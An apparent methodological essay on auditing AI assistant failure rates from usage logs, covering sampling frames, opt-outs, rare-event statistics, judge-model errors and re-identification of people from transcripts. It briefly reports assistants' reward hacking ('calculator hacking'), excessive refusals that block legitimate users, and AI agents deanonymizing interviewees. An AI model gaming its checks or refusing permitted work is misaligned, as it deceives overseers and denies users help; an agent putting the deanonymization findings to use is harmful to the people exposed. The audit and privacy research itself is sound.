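A sample that leaves out business accounts and coding agents misses mistakes an assistant makes while acting on real systems, such as overwriting a customer database, and leaks of one client's information to another. OpenAI acknowledges that Signals probably underrepresents business and technical use. ATLAS has no text from paid API requests because Google does not log it. Many companies build products on these requests, so a failure in a bank's chatbot that runs on Gemini could not appear in ATLAS. Microsoft's study covers only the chat window and leaves out functions such as the Outlook button that summarises an email thread, so it would miss a summary that includes a promise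 nobody made.

Geographic exclusions hide failures specific to a language or a legal system. Microsoft left out data covered by its EU Data Boundary, a commitment to keep European customers' data in Europe. Google had no API content from the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom or Switzerland. An assistant that regularly misstated German tenancy law to business users might look reliable in both companies' samples.

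A sample that excludes minors cannot show how often an assistant engages in sexual role-play with a child or mishandles a teenager's talk of self-harm. The exclusion rule can also be unclear. OpenAI describes the Signals data as coming from accounts with a declared age of at least 18, but the same page also describes excluding users who report an age under 18. Only the first rule removes accounts with no stated age, and both keep children who claim to be adults.

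Removing banned accounts excludes many of the people who tried hardest to misuse the assistant. If someone obtained working malware from ChatGPT and OpenAI then closed the account, the successful request would disappear from the frame along with the failed ones. Deleted chats may be disproportionately embarrassing or distressing, though nobody outside the companies can check. The 2025 ChatGPT paper also left out logged-out users, according to United Nations University. This group may include many first-time users, who have had less chance to learn when an assistant is unreliable.

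Google's exclusion of prompts that received no reply hides the opposite failure, excessive refusal. Some of these prompts broke Google's usage policies, but a filter can also block a nurse who has a legitimate reason to ask about a lethal dose. An audit of excessive refusals would need the excluded records.

Google also dropped queries of fewer than ten tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. This rule would exclude "How much ibuprofen can I take", even though a wrong answer could be dangerous. The rule probably affects languages unequally because, as Iscenko and colleagues mention, the same text may need more tokens in non-English scripts. A question that is too short in English could therefore pass in Hindi.

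Finally, Google grouped similar conversations and discarded any group with fewer than ten users. It had drawn more than 5 million interactions from each service to make up for part of this loss. It ended with 14.65 million, so it must have discarded at least 346,000. Discarding small groups protects people with unusual problems, but it also removes unusual subjects, where a new kind of failure may first appear.

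### Opt-outs and consent

Consent needs separate treatment because users can choose to exclude themselves from the sample. OpenAI can train on conversations from ChatGPT's Free, Plus and Pro plans unless the user opts out, according to its *What if I want to keep my history on*. By default, it does not train on conversations from business, education and API customers. Signals excludes users who have opted out. But opting out applies only to new conversations, and the Signals methodology does not specify what happens to the earlier conversations of someone who opts out mid-month.

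People who opt out probably differ from those who don't. *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023), an interview study of ChatGPT users, describes a man who often tested the model with "all kinds of wild things" and thought that conversations held during an opt-out should stay out of the training data. Another participant objected to training because he was a paying customer. Others kept sharing their data because, at the time, the obvious way to opt out also switched off their chat history, and the form that avoided this was linked from a help article. The interviews are too few and too old to show how large the bias is today, but they suggest that opting out depends on what people use the assistant for, whether they pay and how well they can navigate the settings. All three could affect how often they encounter failures.

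The defaults also change. According to *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), Anthropic trained only on the conversations of users who had opted in until September 2025, when it switched to using conversations unless the user opted out. Suppose a provider made the same switch while publishing monthly failure rates for the conversations it may train on. Its sampling frame would change from volunteers to nearly everyone who had left the setting alone, so the published rate could jump even if the model's behavior had not changed. Different frames also weaken comparisons between companies, since the study found no clear way to opt out in Google's and Meta's policies.

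Consent can also determine how long a record exists. *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy in language models, reports that Anthropic kept conversations for 30 days if the user had opted out of training and for five years otherwise, while Google's default for Gemini was 18 months. Under the 30-day rule, a provider that drew its January sample in mid-March would find no January conversations from users who had opted out. It could leave these conversations out unintentionally and still truthfully report that it had sampled from everything in its logs.

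Asking for explicit consent does not remove the bias. *Bowling with ChatGPT* paid 300 people $5 each to donate their ChatGPT histories and obtained 138,231 conversations. Participants needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. This requirement makes sense for a study of how habits change, but it excludes anyone who tried ChatGPT a few times, got bad answers and gave up.

A provider could reduce the problem by offering one setting for training on conversations and another for counting failures in them. Someone who objects to training may not mind if software checks a conversation for failures and adds one to a total. The provider's privacy policy and the law determine whether it can do this counting without asking users again.

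### How large the error can be

The effect of missing traffic depends on how much is missing and how different it is. Let m be the excluded share of the target population, r the failure rate in the frame and x the failure rate in the excluded part. Then:

true rate = (1 − m) × r + m × x

bias = published rate − true rate = m × (r − x)

Suppose a provider excludes 30 per cent of its traffic, and the excluded traffic fails at a rate of 0.4 per cent while the rest fails at 0.1 per cent. The true rate is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.19 per cent. The provider publishes 0.1 per cent, so the bias is −0.09 percentage points and the published figure is about half the true one.

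A larger sample from this frame would not correct this bias. With a million conversations, the usual 95 per cent margin of error would be about 0.006 percentage points, so the provider would report a range of roughly 0.094 to 0.106 per cent. That range would be accurate for the frame but far from the true rate for the whole population.

A small exclusion can bias the measured failure rate more than a large one if failures are concentrated in the excluded conversations. Suppose a provider removes the 5 per cent of conversations that break its policies, and the assistant gives harmful help in 2 per cent of those but only 0.01 per cent of the rest. The true rate is about 0.11 per cent, 11 times the published rate. Exclusions can also bias the rate upwards, for example if a provider leaves out business users and they encounter fewer failures than consumers. With several exclusions, the biases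 combine and may partly cancel.

The excluded share, m, has to be measured in the same unit as the rate. If accounts that have opted out make up 10 per cent of users but send 30 per cent of messages, m is 30 per cent for a failure rate per message.

Outsiders rarely know x, but they can still use the formula, though only if the provider publishes m. Suppose a regulator in the first example would act if the true rate were above 0.15 per cent. The frame contributes 0.07 percentage points, so the excluded 30 per cent would have to contribute the other 0.08, which means a failure rate of about 0.27 per cent. The regulator can then judge whether excluded users plausibly meet this failure 2.7 times as often as the others. They probably don't if the failure is a factual error about geography, but it is very likely plausible if the failure is help with fraud and the exclusion covers banned accounts.

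### What a frame statement should disclose

A provider that publishes a sample, or a rate calculated from one, should publish a frame statement with it. The statement should contain:

- The audit question and the exact quantity, including the denominator.
- The target population, with products, plans, countries and dates.
- The sampling unit, the method of drawing it, and the rule for conversations or tasks that run past the end of the period.
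- The contents of a record, such as attachments, tool calls and memory, and how much of it the judge model saw.
- The date on which the provider assembled the frame, and how long it keeps each type of record.
- Every exclusion in the order the provider applied it, with the reason and the number of conversations, messages and users it removed.
- The failure rate in each excluded group that the provider is able to measure, and an estimate of the group's size where it keeps no text.
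- Any change in the rules, the defaults or the logging since the last release.

The order of the exclusions matters because they overlap. A deleted chat may also belong to a minor who has opted out, and readers will overestimate the missing share if the provider counts it three times. If a provider samples from a table that is already a sample, as OpenAI does for Signals, the statement should cover both stages.

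The dates need the same precision. Counts and colleagues report drawing 15,000 conversations a day between 14 and 21 February, for a total of 105,000. That total matches seven days of sampling, but the range covers eight if both end dates are included. The discrepancy hardly matters in a study of office work, but in an audit of an incident that began on 21 February, it would determine whether the sample could contain the incident.

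Publishing the number of records removed would reveal very little about any individual, except where a group is tiny. Companies already release comparable figures. OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) lists 751,976 requests worldwide in 2024 to delete personal data. That figure covers formal requests, and OpenAI has not published the number of chats that people deleted from their history.

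## Sample size, stratification and weights when failures are rare

Once a provider has fixed its sampling frame, it has to decide how many conversations to draw and whether each should have the same chance of selection. A random sample of 10,000 conversations is enough to measure a common behaviour, such as one with a rate of 20 per cent, to within about one percentage point. Serious failures are often far rarer. In real use of GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found fabricated facts in 322 of every 100,000 replies, but unsafe help with self-harm in only 3.7.

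### What a simple random sample can show

Suppose a provider draws n conversations at random and finds no failures. If the true rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible at the usual 95 per cent level is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. A sample of 100,000 conversations with no failures rules out rates above about 0.003 per cent, the limit Sheahan and Carroll relied on in their WildChat test. But if the assistant has 100 million conversations a month, a rate just under that limit would still mean nearly 3,000 failures a month.

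If the sample does contain failures, the precision of the estimate depends almost entirely on how many it contains. The relative standard error (the standard error divided by the rate) is about 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of failures. At a true rate of 0.01 per cent, 100,000 conversations contain about 10 failures, so the relative standard error is 32 per cent. Reducing it to 10 per cent takes 100 failures, and therefore a million conversations. Comparing months is harder still. If a provider finds 10 failures in one month and 15 in the next, the increase of five has a standard error of about five, so it could easily be due to chance.

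Looking for new kinds of failure also takes a larger sample, because an auditor may overlook a single odd case. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would catch any new misbehaviour that occurred at least ten times in the sample, and allowed for up to ten new types. With about 700,000 conversations, the rule of three alone would put an upper limit of 0.0004 per cent on the rate of an undetected failure. Their stricter conditions raised that limit to 0.00286 per cent. A failure at that rate would occur 20 times on average, and fewer than ten times in only one sample in 200. The assumption that the audit never misses a failure with ten cases is the weak point, because the evidence for it comes from one fairly common behaviour, calculator hacking.

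### Oversampling suspicious conversations

A provider can learn more from the same number of labels by sampling more heavily where failures are likely. In stratified sampling, it divides the frame into groups, called strata, such as languages, and draws a separate random sample from each. If 2 per cent of conversations are in Polish, a simple random sample of 100,000 includes about 2,000 of them, and finding no failures there rules out only rates above 0.15 per cent. With stratification, the provider can make the Polish sample as large as it needs.

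When failures are rare, the most useful way to group conversations is by how likely they seem to contain one. The provider scores every conversation with a cheap classifier and samples heavily from those it flags. If classifying all traffic costs too much, the provider can use two-phase sampling. It runs the classifier on a large random sample, then draws smaller samples from the flagged and unflagged conversations for careful labelling.

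Oversampling would make failures look far too common if the analyst simply counted them. The standard correction, which Horvitz and Thompson published in 1952, weights each sampled conversation by one over its chance of selection, π:

estimated number of failures = sum of 1/π over the sampled conversations that contain a failure

Counting each sampled failure 1/π times, where π is its chance of selection, gives an estimate of the total number of failures. Dividing that total by the number of conversations in the frame gives the estimated failure rate. A failure with a 1 in 100 chance of selection appears in an average of one sample out of 100 and counts as 100 failures when it does, so on average it counts once. In two-phase sampling, π is the chance of selection in the first phase multiplied by the chance in the second. This weighting cannot correct for conversations with no chance of selection,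 so the provider must also sample unflagged conversations.

Pinterest has used a sampling system every day for over a year to measure how often its users see content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) explains that each item's chance of selection depends on its number of views multiplied by a risk score. A small constant keeps every item's chance above zero. Using the risk score raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11 compared with sampling by views alone.

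The risk score never serves as a label, so a worse classifier makes the estimate less precise without biasing it. When Dobi and colleagues badly degraded the scores in a simulation, the interval widened by 63 per cent, but the bias stayed below 0.3 per cent of the rate. Oversampling too aggressively widens the interval more. Raising the score to the fourth power made it 2.9 times as wide as using the score itself did, because a few items then carried very large weights.

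### A worked example

In this example, an assistant has 100 million conversations in a month, and 10,000 of them contain a particular failure, so the true failure rate is 0.01 per cent. A classifier flags 1 per cent of the conversations and catches 80 per cent of the failures. The 1 million flagged conversations therefore include 8,000 failures, a rate of 0.8 per cent, while the other 99 million include 2,000, a rate of about 0.002 per cent. The provider can label 100,000 conversations, and we assume for now that every label is correct.

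The variance of the estimated rate is the sum of one term for each group:

variance = W₁² × p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + W₂² × p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂

W is the group's share of traffic, p its failure rate and n the number of conversations drawn from it. With 10,000 draws from the flagged group and 90,000 from the rest:

flagged: 0.01² × 0.008 × 0.992 / 10,000 ≈ 0.8 × 10⁻¹⁰

unflagged: 0.99² × 0.0000202 / 90,000 ≈ 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁰

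The sum is 3.0 × 10⁻¹⁰. Its square root, the standard error, is about 0.0017 per cent, or 17 per cent of the true rate.

| Design | Flagged failures found, on average | Unflagged failures found, on average | Relative standard error | Share of variance from unflagged group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample of 100,000 | 8 | 2 | 32% | not separated |
| 50,000 flagged, 50,000 unflagged | 400 | 1 | 20% | 96% |
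| 10,000 flagged, 90,000 unflagged | 80 | 1.8 | 17% | 73% |

The even split finds about five times as many failures as the 10,000/90,000 design but measures the rate less precisely, because each unflagged conversation in the sample carries more weight. In the 10,000/90,000 design, each flagged conversation stands for 100 and each unflagged one for 1,100. On average the sample contains 80 flagged failures and 1.8 unflagged ones, which gives an estimate of 80 × 100 + 1.8 × 1,100, or about 10,000 failures. Finding one more or one fewer unflagged failure changes that estimate by 1,100, or 11 per cent, compared with 1,980 under the even split. The even split is therefore the better choice only for a provider that wants examples to study rather than a precise rate.

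Most of the error therefore comes from the failures that the classifier missed. Even if the provider labelled all one million flagged conversations, but still drew only 90,000 of the others, the relative standard error would only fall to 15 per cent. The ideal split of the 100,000 draws takes about 16,700 from the flagged conversations, but this is barely better than taking 10,000. Improving the classifier helps more. If it caught 95 per cent of failures while still flagging 1 per cent of traffic, the error would fall to 12 per cent.

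The usual margin of error can also mislead. About one in six samples under the 10,000/90,000 design contain no unflagged failure. The estimate is then around 0.008 per cent. The standard formula treats the unflagged rate as zero and gives a range of about 0.0063 to 0.0097 per cent, which excludes the true rate. In that case the provider should apply the rule of three to the 90,000 unflagged conversations and allow for up to another 0.0033 percentage points.

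The effective sample size, a common summary of weighted samples, can make a design look worse than it is. Leslie Kish's formula for it, which Pinterest displays on its dashboards, is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. The even split is much better than a simple random sample of 100,000 because most of the failures are in the heavily sampled group, yet the formula gives it an effective sample size of only about 51,000. Readers of a release need the number of failures found in each group as well as the weights.

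The methods so far concern failures that have already happened, but chance also affects the model's reply, and the same prompt might produce a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies the same principle to replies by sampling in a way that makes harmful ones more likely, then reweighting. On StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, estimates from 1,000 such samples per request mostly agreed with estimates from 10,000 ordinary ones. A provider could test suspicious prompts from its logs this way, but it could not use the result as a count of past failures because the method estimates what the model might do next time. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as still in its infancy.

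### Screening without checking the rest

An Anthropic study shows how published rates can omit cases when researchers don't sample the unflagged group. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined conversations in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. The researchers drew 1,499,397 consumer conversations at random from one week in December 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, screened them and flagged 110,233 (7.35 per cent). The larger Claude Opus 4.5 labelled only the flagged conversations, so the published rates leave out any case that Haiku missed.

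To see how much the screening missed, Sharma and colleagues ran both models on 5,000 conversations that users had submitted as feedback. Haiku screened out 12 per cent of those that Opus rated moderate or severe on at least one measure. They report that 0.048 per cent of conversations showed a user actually adopting a distorted view of reality, with a 95 per cent range of 0.045 to 0.052. If the screening also missed 12 per cent of these, the rate would be about 0.055 per cent, which is above that range.

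The 12 per cent may not apply to ordinary traffic either, because the screening removed 78 per cent of the feedback conversations but 93 per cent of the random ones. Labelling a few tens of thousands of the removed conversations would have measured the loss for the more common categories, though probably not for one this rare.

### Heavy users and changing weeks

If a provider draws conversations one at a time from the whole log, the formulas above hold even when a few people account for most of the failures. They stop holding if it draws users and takes all their conversations, as it must to detect failures that develop over several sessions. Conversations by the same person tend to resemble each other, so the twentieth adds less information than the first. Kish's 1965 textbook *Survey Sampling* expresses the loss as a design effect, the factor by which the variance grows:

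design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of conversations per user, and ρ is the correlation between failures in two conversations by the same user. With 5,000 users, m = 20 and ρ = 0.05, the design effect is 1.95. The 100,000 conversations give about as much precision as 51,000 independent ones, and at a true failure rate of 0.01 per cent the relative standard error rises from 32 to 44 per cent.

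Heavy users make this much worse. When users contribute different numbers of conversations, m becomes the sum of the squared numbers of conversations divided by their total. Suppose 4,000 users contribute 5 conversations each and 200 contribute 400 each. The total is again 100,000 and the mean is only 24 per user, but m is 321. The design effect is 17, so the sample is about as precise as 5,900 independent conversations. The provider can reduce this effect by capping how many conversations it takes from each person and weighting them to compensate. It can calculate the margin of error with a bootstrap, which redraws users from the sample many times and recalculates the rate each time. The bootstrap has to redraw whole users, because redrawing single conversations would treat them as independent and understate the margin of error.

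Failure rates also vary over time. Williams and colleagues compared weekly failure rates and found that, for the typical category, rates varied more during one model's deployment than they changed from one model to the next. Updates to the model's standing instructions may explain part of this variation. Even so, a provider that samples one week and publishes the result as a quarterly rate will understate its uncertainty, however large the sample.

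It is safer to treat each day as a stratum and draw the same fraction of conversations every day. If the fraction varies, weights can restore each day to its true share. OpenAI does this in Signals, where no day's weight exceeds 1.5. Averaging over a week reduces variance less when each day resembles the one before. If neighbouring days have a correlation of 0.3 and days further apart have none, the variance of a seven-day average is about 51 per cent larger than if all the days were independent, according to a formula from Dobi and colleagues.

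### How judge errors swamp a rare failure

In practice a judge model supplies most of the labels. Its sensitivity, r, is the share of real failures it flags. Its specificity is the share of harmless conversations it passes, and its false-positive rate, f, is one minus the specificity. Then:

reported rate = r × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

As in the earlier example, a judge that catches every failure and has a specificity of 99.9 per cent will report a true rate of 0.1 per cent as roughly 0.2 per cent. At a true rate of 0.01 per cent, the same judge will report 0.11 per cent, of which 0.01 is real failures and 0.10 is false alarms, so ten of every eleven reported failures will be false. Sensitivity affects the reported rate much less. If the judge caught only 90 per cent of the failures, the reported rate would be 0.109 per cent.

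Stratified sampling does not solve this. In the 10,000/90,000 design, such a judge would flag about 90 harmless conversations among the 90,000. Each has a weight of 1,100, so they would add about 99,000 false failures to the estimate, when the true total is 10,000.

Published checks of judge models are usually far too small to establish a specificity of 99.9 per cent. Sharma and colleagues compared Opus 4.5 with a human reader on 50 feedback conversations, each rated on seven scales. The two gave the same rating in 74 per cent of cases, and their ratings differed by at most one of the four severity levels in 96 per cent. That agreement is respectable, but even a judge that raised no false alarms in 50 harmless conversations could, by the rule of three, have a false-positive rate of up to 6 per cent.

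For the rarest categories, the researchers adjusted the judge's instructions until its answers matched their own on a handful of examples. They argue that a judge prone to false alarms would have produced many spurious cases during their search for those examples. This makes a very high false-positive rate unlikely, but even a low one could account for much of a reported rate as small as 0.018 per cent, which is one of theirs. To show that false alarms made up no more than about a tenth of that rate, people would have to check about 167,000 harmless conversations and find none.

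A judge's accuracy can also vary between categories. *How People Use ChatGPT: Conversation-Level Evidence from India, Nigeria, Brazil, and Pakistan* (2026) compared a judge with a human reader on 194 real conversations. The judge was fairly reliable at recognising users who were asking for information or for a piece of work. The study called messages that did neither "expressing". The judge found 78 per cent of the true cases of expressing, but only 35 per cent of the conversations it put in that class belonged there. It therefore overstated the size of the class by a factor of about 2.2, and the study treats its figure as an upper bound.

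The opposite error occurred in an ordering agent for a Singapore coffee brand. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, reviewed 100 generated test conversations with the agent and confirmed 23 defects, such as mishandled order confirmations, none of which the automated check had flagged. In a later set of 220, the judge noted suspected bugs in 125, but it could only score intent, brand voice and personalisation. It put nearly all the confirmation and shopping-cart problems under brand voice, and the automated check ignored those scores. This is a small study by one company, but it shows that an outsider needs to see a judge's instructions and categories as well as its error rates.

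### Correcting the reported rate

If people have measured the judge's errors, an analyst can rearrange the equation for the reported rate. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (reported rate − f) / (r − f)

With a reported rate of 0.109 per cent, f at 0.1 per cent and r at 90 per cent, this gives the correct 0.01 per cent. But the result is very sensitive to f. If f were measured as 0.09 per cent, the answer would double to 0.021 per cent, and at 0.11 per cent it would be negative. Dobi and colleagues apply the correction once f exceeds about a tenth of the reported rate, and here f is over nine-tenths of that rate.

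*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a variance formula that includes the uncertainty in r and f. By that formula, people would have to check about 1.4 million harmless conversations to keep the error from f alone below 30 per cent of the true rate in this example. Random variation in the main sample is a problem even if f is known exactly. Among 100,000 random conversations, the judge flags about 109, give or take 10. Subtracting the 100 expected false alarms leaves 9, give or take 10.

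The correction also depends on the judge making the same errors on the new data as on the data used to check it. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measures judge quality as r − f, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.53 on one model's answers and 0.18 on another's. Using the same correction for several models can therefore rank them in the wrong order, and in the biology test it did so with apparent confidence. A provider should recheck its judge whenever it releases a new model. If a judge never flags anything, as in the coffee-ordering case, no formula can recover the true rate.

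A newer method, prediction-powered inference, doesn't need separate estimates of r and f. People label a random subset of the sample, and the analyst uses their disagreements with the judge to correct its overall rate:

estimate = judge's rate in the full sample + average of (human label − judge label) in the subset

A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge's labels (1 for a failure, 0 otherwise) less influence when they are less informative. Fiedler found it more stable than the Rogan–Gladen correction when judges were poor, but PPI++ requires a human-labelled subset that represents the target traffic. Rogan–Gladen requires only that the judge's error rates be the same in the subset as in the target traffic, so people can measure them on a set with extra failures added. However, Dobi and colleagues warn that judges may make more mistakes on high-risk content, and they draw their checking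 sample by the same method as the main one.

Neither method works well with a plain random subset when failures are this rare. A random subset of 5,000 conversations would contain about five false alarms and probably no real failure. The standard error of the prediction-powered estimate would be about 0.045 percentage points, which is 4.5 times the true rate.

A better plan is to use the judge as another screening step and have people read every conversation it flags. In the 10,000/90,000 design, a judge with 90 per cent sensitivity would flag about 82 conversations in the suspicious group and 92 in the other. Reading those 174 would remove nearly all the false alarms but would not recover the failures the judge missed. Those are hard to count by reading a sample, because only about eight of the roughly 9,900 suspicious conversations the judge did not flag are failures. Still, missing a tenth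 of the failures is a much smaller error than reporting eleven times too many.

### If nobody may read the conversations

All of these corrections require people to read some real conversations, which providers often forbid to protect privacy. OpenAI's researchers did not see the raw messages behind Signals. In Sharma and colleagues' study, software processed the random sample without human review, so the checks relied on feedback conversations. Under such a rule, the provider can't measure r or f on the traffic it is reporting on. If the judge's sensitivity is 90 per cent but its false-positive rate is unknown, a reported rate of 0.109 per cent is compatible with any true rate from zero to about 0.12 per cent, however many conversations the provider samples.

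Each substitute has a limitation. People can read conversations whose authors consent, but these may differ in content from ordinary traffic. Engineers can plant invented failures in the log and count how many the judge finds. This gives some idea of the judge's sensitivity but not of its false-positive rate, which matters more when failures are rare. A second judge model can reveal disagreements, but both models may misinterpret a joke or a piece of fiction in the same way.

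The provider could also assume limits on the judge's errors, an approach that *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) develops. If the provider could justify a false-positive rate between 0.05 and 0.1 per cent, the range for the true rate would narrow to between 0.01 and 0.066 per cent. The top of that range is still more than six times the bottom, and outsiders would have to trust that the assumed limits are right.

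Publishing only the trend would cancel out false alarms if their rate stayed constant, but it can change with the traffic. If users began writing more crime fiction and the judge's false-positive rate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, the reported rate would rise by 0.02 percentage points, twice the true rate, with no change in the assistant's behaviour. Somebody has to read the flagged conversations to tell this apart from a real deterioration. In the worked example there are fewer than 200 of them, so a few authorised reviewers could read them without opening the rest of the log.

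## How people are identified from transcripts, and what redaction and rewriting prevent

If only authorised reviewers read the flagged conversations, everyone else has to trust their verdicts. Publishing the conversations would let any doctor or journalist check those verdicts. It would also let strangers try to work out who wrote the conversations, and deleting the names is not enough to keep them from succeeding.

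Suppose the village's only vet, from the earlier example of unsafe advice about medicines, is called Ruth Calder and the village is Glenmarrow (both names are invented). She first asks the assistant to polish a notice for the parish newsletter about her surgery's new hours. Then she writes that she has Addison's disease, a rare hormone deficiency, takes 20 mg of hydrocortisone a day and has been vomiting since last night. She adds that Tom at Hill Farm, who is just home from a hip operation, has been vomiting too. She asks whether to change her dose, and the assistant tells her to take 10 mg a day until her stomach settles. This advice is dangerous because people with Addison's disease usually need more hydrocortisone when they are ill, and may need an emergency injection if they can't keep tablets down.

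### How a conversation points to its author

Ordinary facts can identify someone when combined. In a country of 50 million adults, if one in 10,000 has Addison's disease and one in 2,000 is a vet, and the two are unrelated, only two or three people are vets with Addison's disease (50,000,000 ÷ 10,000 ÷ 2,000 = 2.5). But some facts are much easier to look up than others. A stranger can find the vet in Glenmarrow, while no public list names the people with Addison's disease. The stranger could identify Ruth from her job and village, and would then learn about her illness from the transcript.

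Pasted text can identify a person even faster. Anyone who searched for a sentence from the newsletter notice might find the published page, with Ruth's name at the bottom. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) mentions earlier research that matched ChatGPT logs to published articles containing machine-written text.

Writing style and recurring subjects can also link several chats by one user. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, tested this on more than 175,000 conversations from WildChat and from SWE-Chat, a collection of developers' sessions with coding agents. Their program stored earlier conversations from known users, then tried to identify who wrote later, unlabelled ones by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's content. It correctly matched at least one conversation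 for up to about 10 per cent of the WildChat users in its records and for 50 to 75 per cent of the SWE-Chat users, of whom there were only about 30. At these settings, it also wrongly matched 10 per cent of the users who were not in its records.

Those false matches limit what an intruder could do with the method alone. Suppose someone holds old chats from 100 of the 1,000 people in a release. At the WildChat rates, the program would correctly match about 10 of the 100 and wrongly match about 90 of the other 900. The intruder could still check those roughly 100 matches against the facts in the text. A provider can make linking harder by publishing only one conversation per user, without any user code, but outsiders then cannot study failures that develop over several chats.

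The best-known case of such linking began in August 2006, when the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by roughly 650,000 users. AOL had replaced each account name with a number, so each person's searches could still be grouped together. Within days, New York Times reporters had traced one user, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia, from searches that mentioned her town and people with her surname. AOL withdrew the file, but copies had already spread.

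Twenty years later, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, gave 40 of these search histories to an AI agent that could search the web. They excluded histories in which people identified themselves outright and chose ones in which the same places, jobs or interests recurred. The agent named 10 people whose identities the researchers could confirm from public evidence. This selection makes the result a poor guide to the average AOL user's risk, but it shows that software can now make identifications that once took a reporter's time.

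### Personal information in chat logs

People disclose a lot of personal information in chats, mostly in passing. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) uses complete ChatGPT histories collected from volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. A language model flagged personal information in 34.5 per cent of the 1.24 million messages. About a quarter of the flagged messages concerned work or education, and only 2 per cent contained what the study classed as personal identifiers. A filter that removes only names and numbers therefore misses most of this information.

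Public datasets such as WildChat and ShareGPT also contain personal information. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, by Tran, Lu and colleagues, reports that earlier studies found email addresses, passport numbers, health conditions and locations in these datasets, and that the discovery of social security numbers and other personal details led to ShareGPT's withdrawal.

A model can also infer things that users never state. Zaman and Garimella removed every message that a language model had flagged as an explicit statement about the user's age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. They then asked the same model to guess the country, gender and age bracket of each of 1,057 users from the remaining messages. Its F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms into one number where 1 is perfect, were 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket.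 Always guessing the most common answer would have scored 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23.

The errors followed stereotypes. The model misidentified about half of the women as men, often because they discussed technical subjects, and it placed nobody aged 45 or over in the right age bracket. Removing explicit statements therefore doesn't stop a model from correctly inferring some users' traits and drawing false conclusions about others.

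### AI agents as investigators

In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews that an AI system, Anthropic Interviewer, had conducted with professionals about their use of AI. The company had redacted some details. From the 125 interviews with scientists, Li picked out the 24 that mentioned a published work. Li then used language models with web search to look for each work and found six. Some of these were theses, which have a single author and so identify the interviewee. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

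*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tried to identify 33 of the same scientists. Its agent named 11, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct. The widest test, *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026), tried to identify the people interviewed in all 1,250 transcripts. It accepted a match only if at least three of four runs found the same person, which left 43 people, or 3.4 per cent. Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm these matches, because the dataset contains no names. The interviews asked people to describe their work, so ordinary conversations probably contain fewer clues. If the same share were identifiable in a release of 100,000 conversations from different people, about 3,400 of them would be exposed.

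To measure how often identification succeeds, researchers need people whose identities they already know. Lermen and colleagues found 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They summarised each user's posts, removed links, handles and other direct identifiers, and asked an agent to find the person. It named 226 correctly (67 per cent) and 25 wrongly, for $1 to $4 per profile. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these users are easier to find than most people because they had not tried to hide.

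Wen and Li built their test from 822 invented interviews. Each interview contained no names, but it included public facts about a real person who had introduced themselves on Reddit. The five best of 15 model set-ups identified 47 to 48 per cent of the people. Two of those five use models that anyone can download, so the safeguards on commercial services would not prevent people from being identified this way. Without searching the web, three models still identified 15 to 28 per cent of the people from what they had learned in training.

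The risk varied widely by profession. Averaged across the set-ups, high-confidence guesses correctly identified 51 per cent of professors but only 6 per cent of actors. Wen and Li attribute this to professors' affiliations and publications, which are easy to find online and together point to one person. The models rated their own confidence, and in six of the set-ups 89 to 97 per cent of the high-confidence guesses were right, so an intruder could keep only those guesses and be fairly sure of them.

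Auditors could identify people by accident. In a controlled test, Ko and colleagues gave agents anonymous records and a second source with overlapping details. Claude 4.5 identified the right person in 16 of 20 cases while doing an ordinary analysis that did not ask for anyone's identity. Auditors who use a judge model on published transcripts should therefore switch off its web search, although the model may still recognise some people from its training.

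### When a transcript counts as anonymous

European data protection law does not cover information that is truly anonymous, so providers have a strong reason to claim that a release meets that standard. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, has proposed three criteria in its draft guidelines 02/2026. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) sets them out as follows, and Ruth's conversation would fail all three even without her name:

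- No isolation: the data contains no combination of attributes that is unique to one person. Ruth is the only vet in her village.
- No linkage: nobody can match the data to information about the same person held elsewhere. The newsletter notice leads to Ruth's name.
- No inference: the data supports no specific, meaningful conclusion about an individual. A reader could conclude that the vet in Glenmarrow has Addison's disease.

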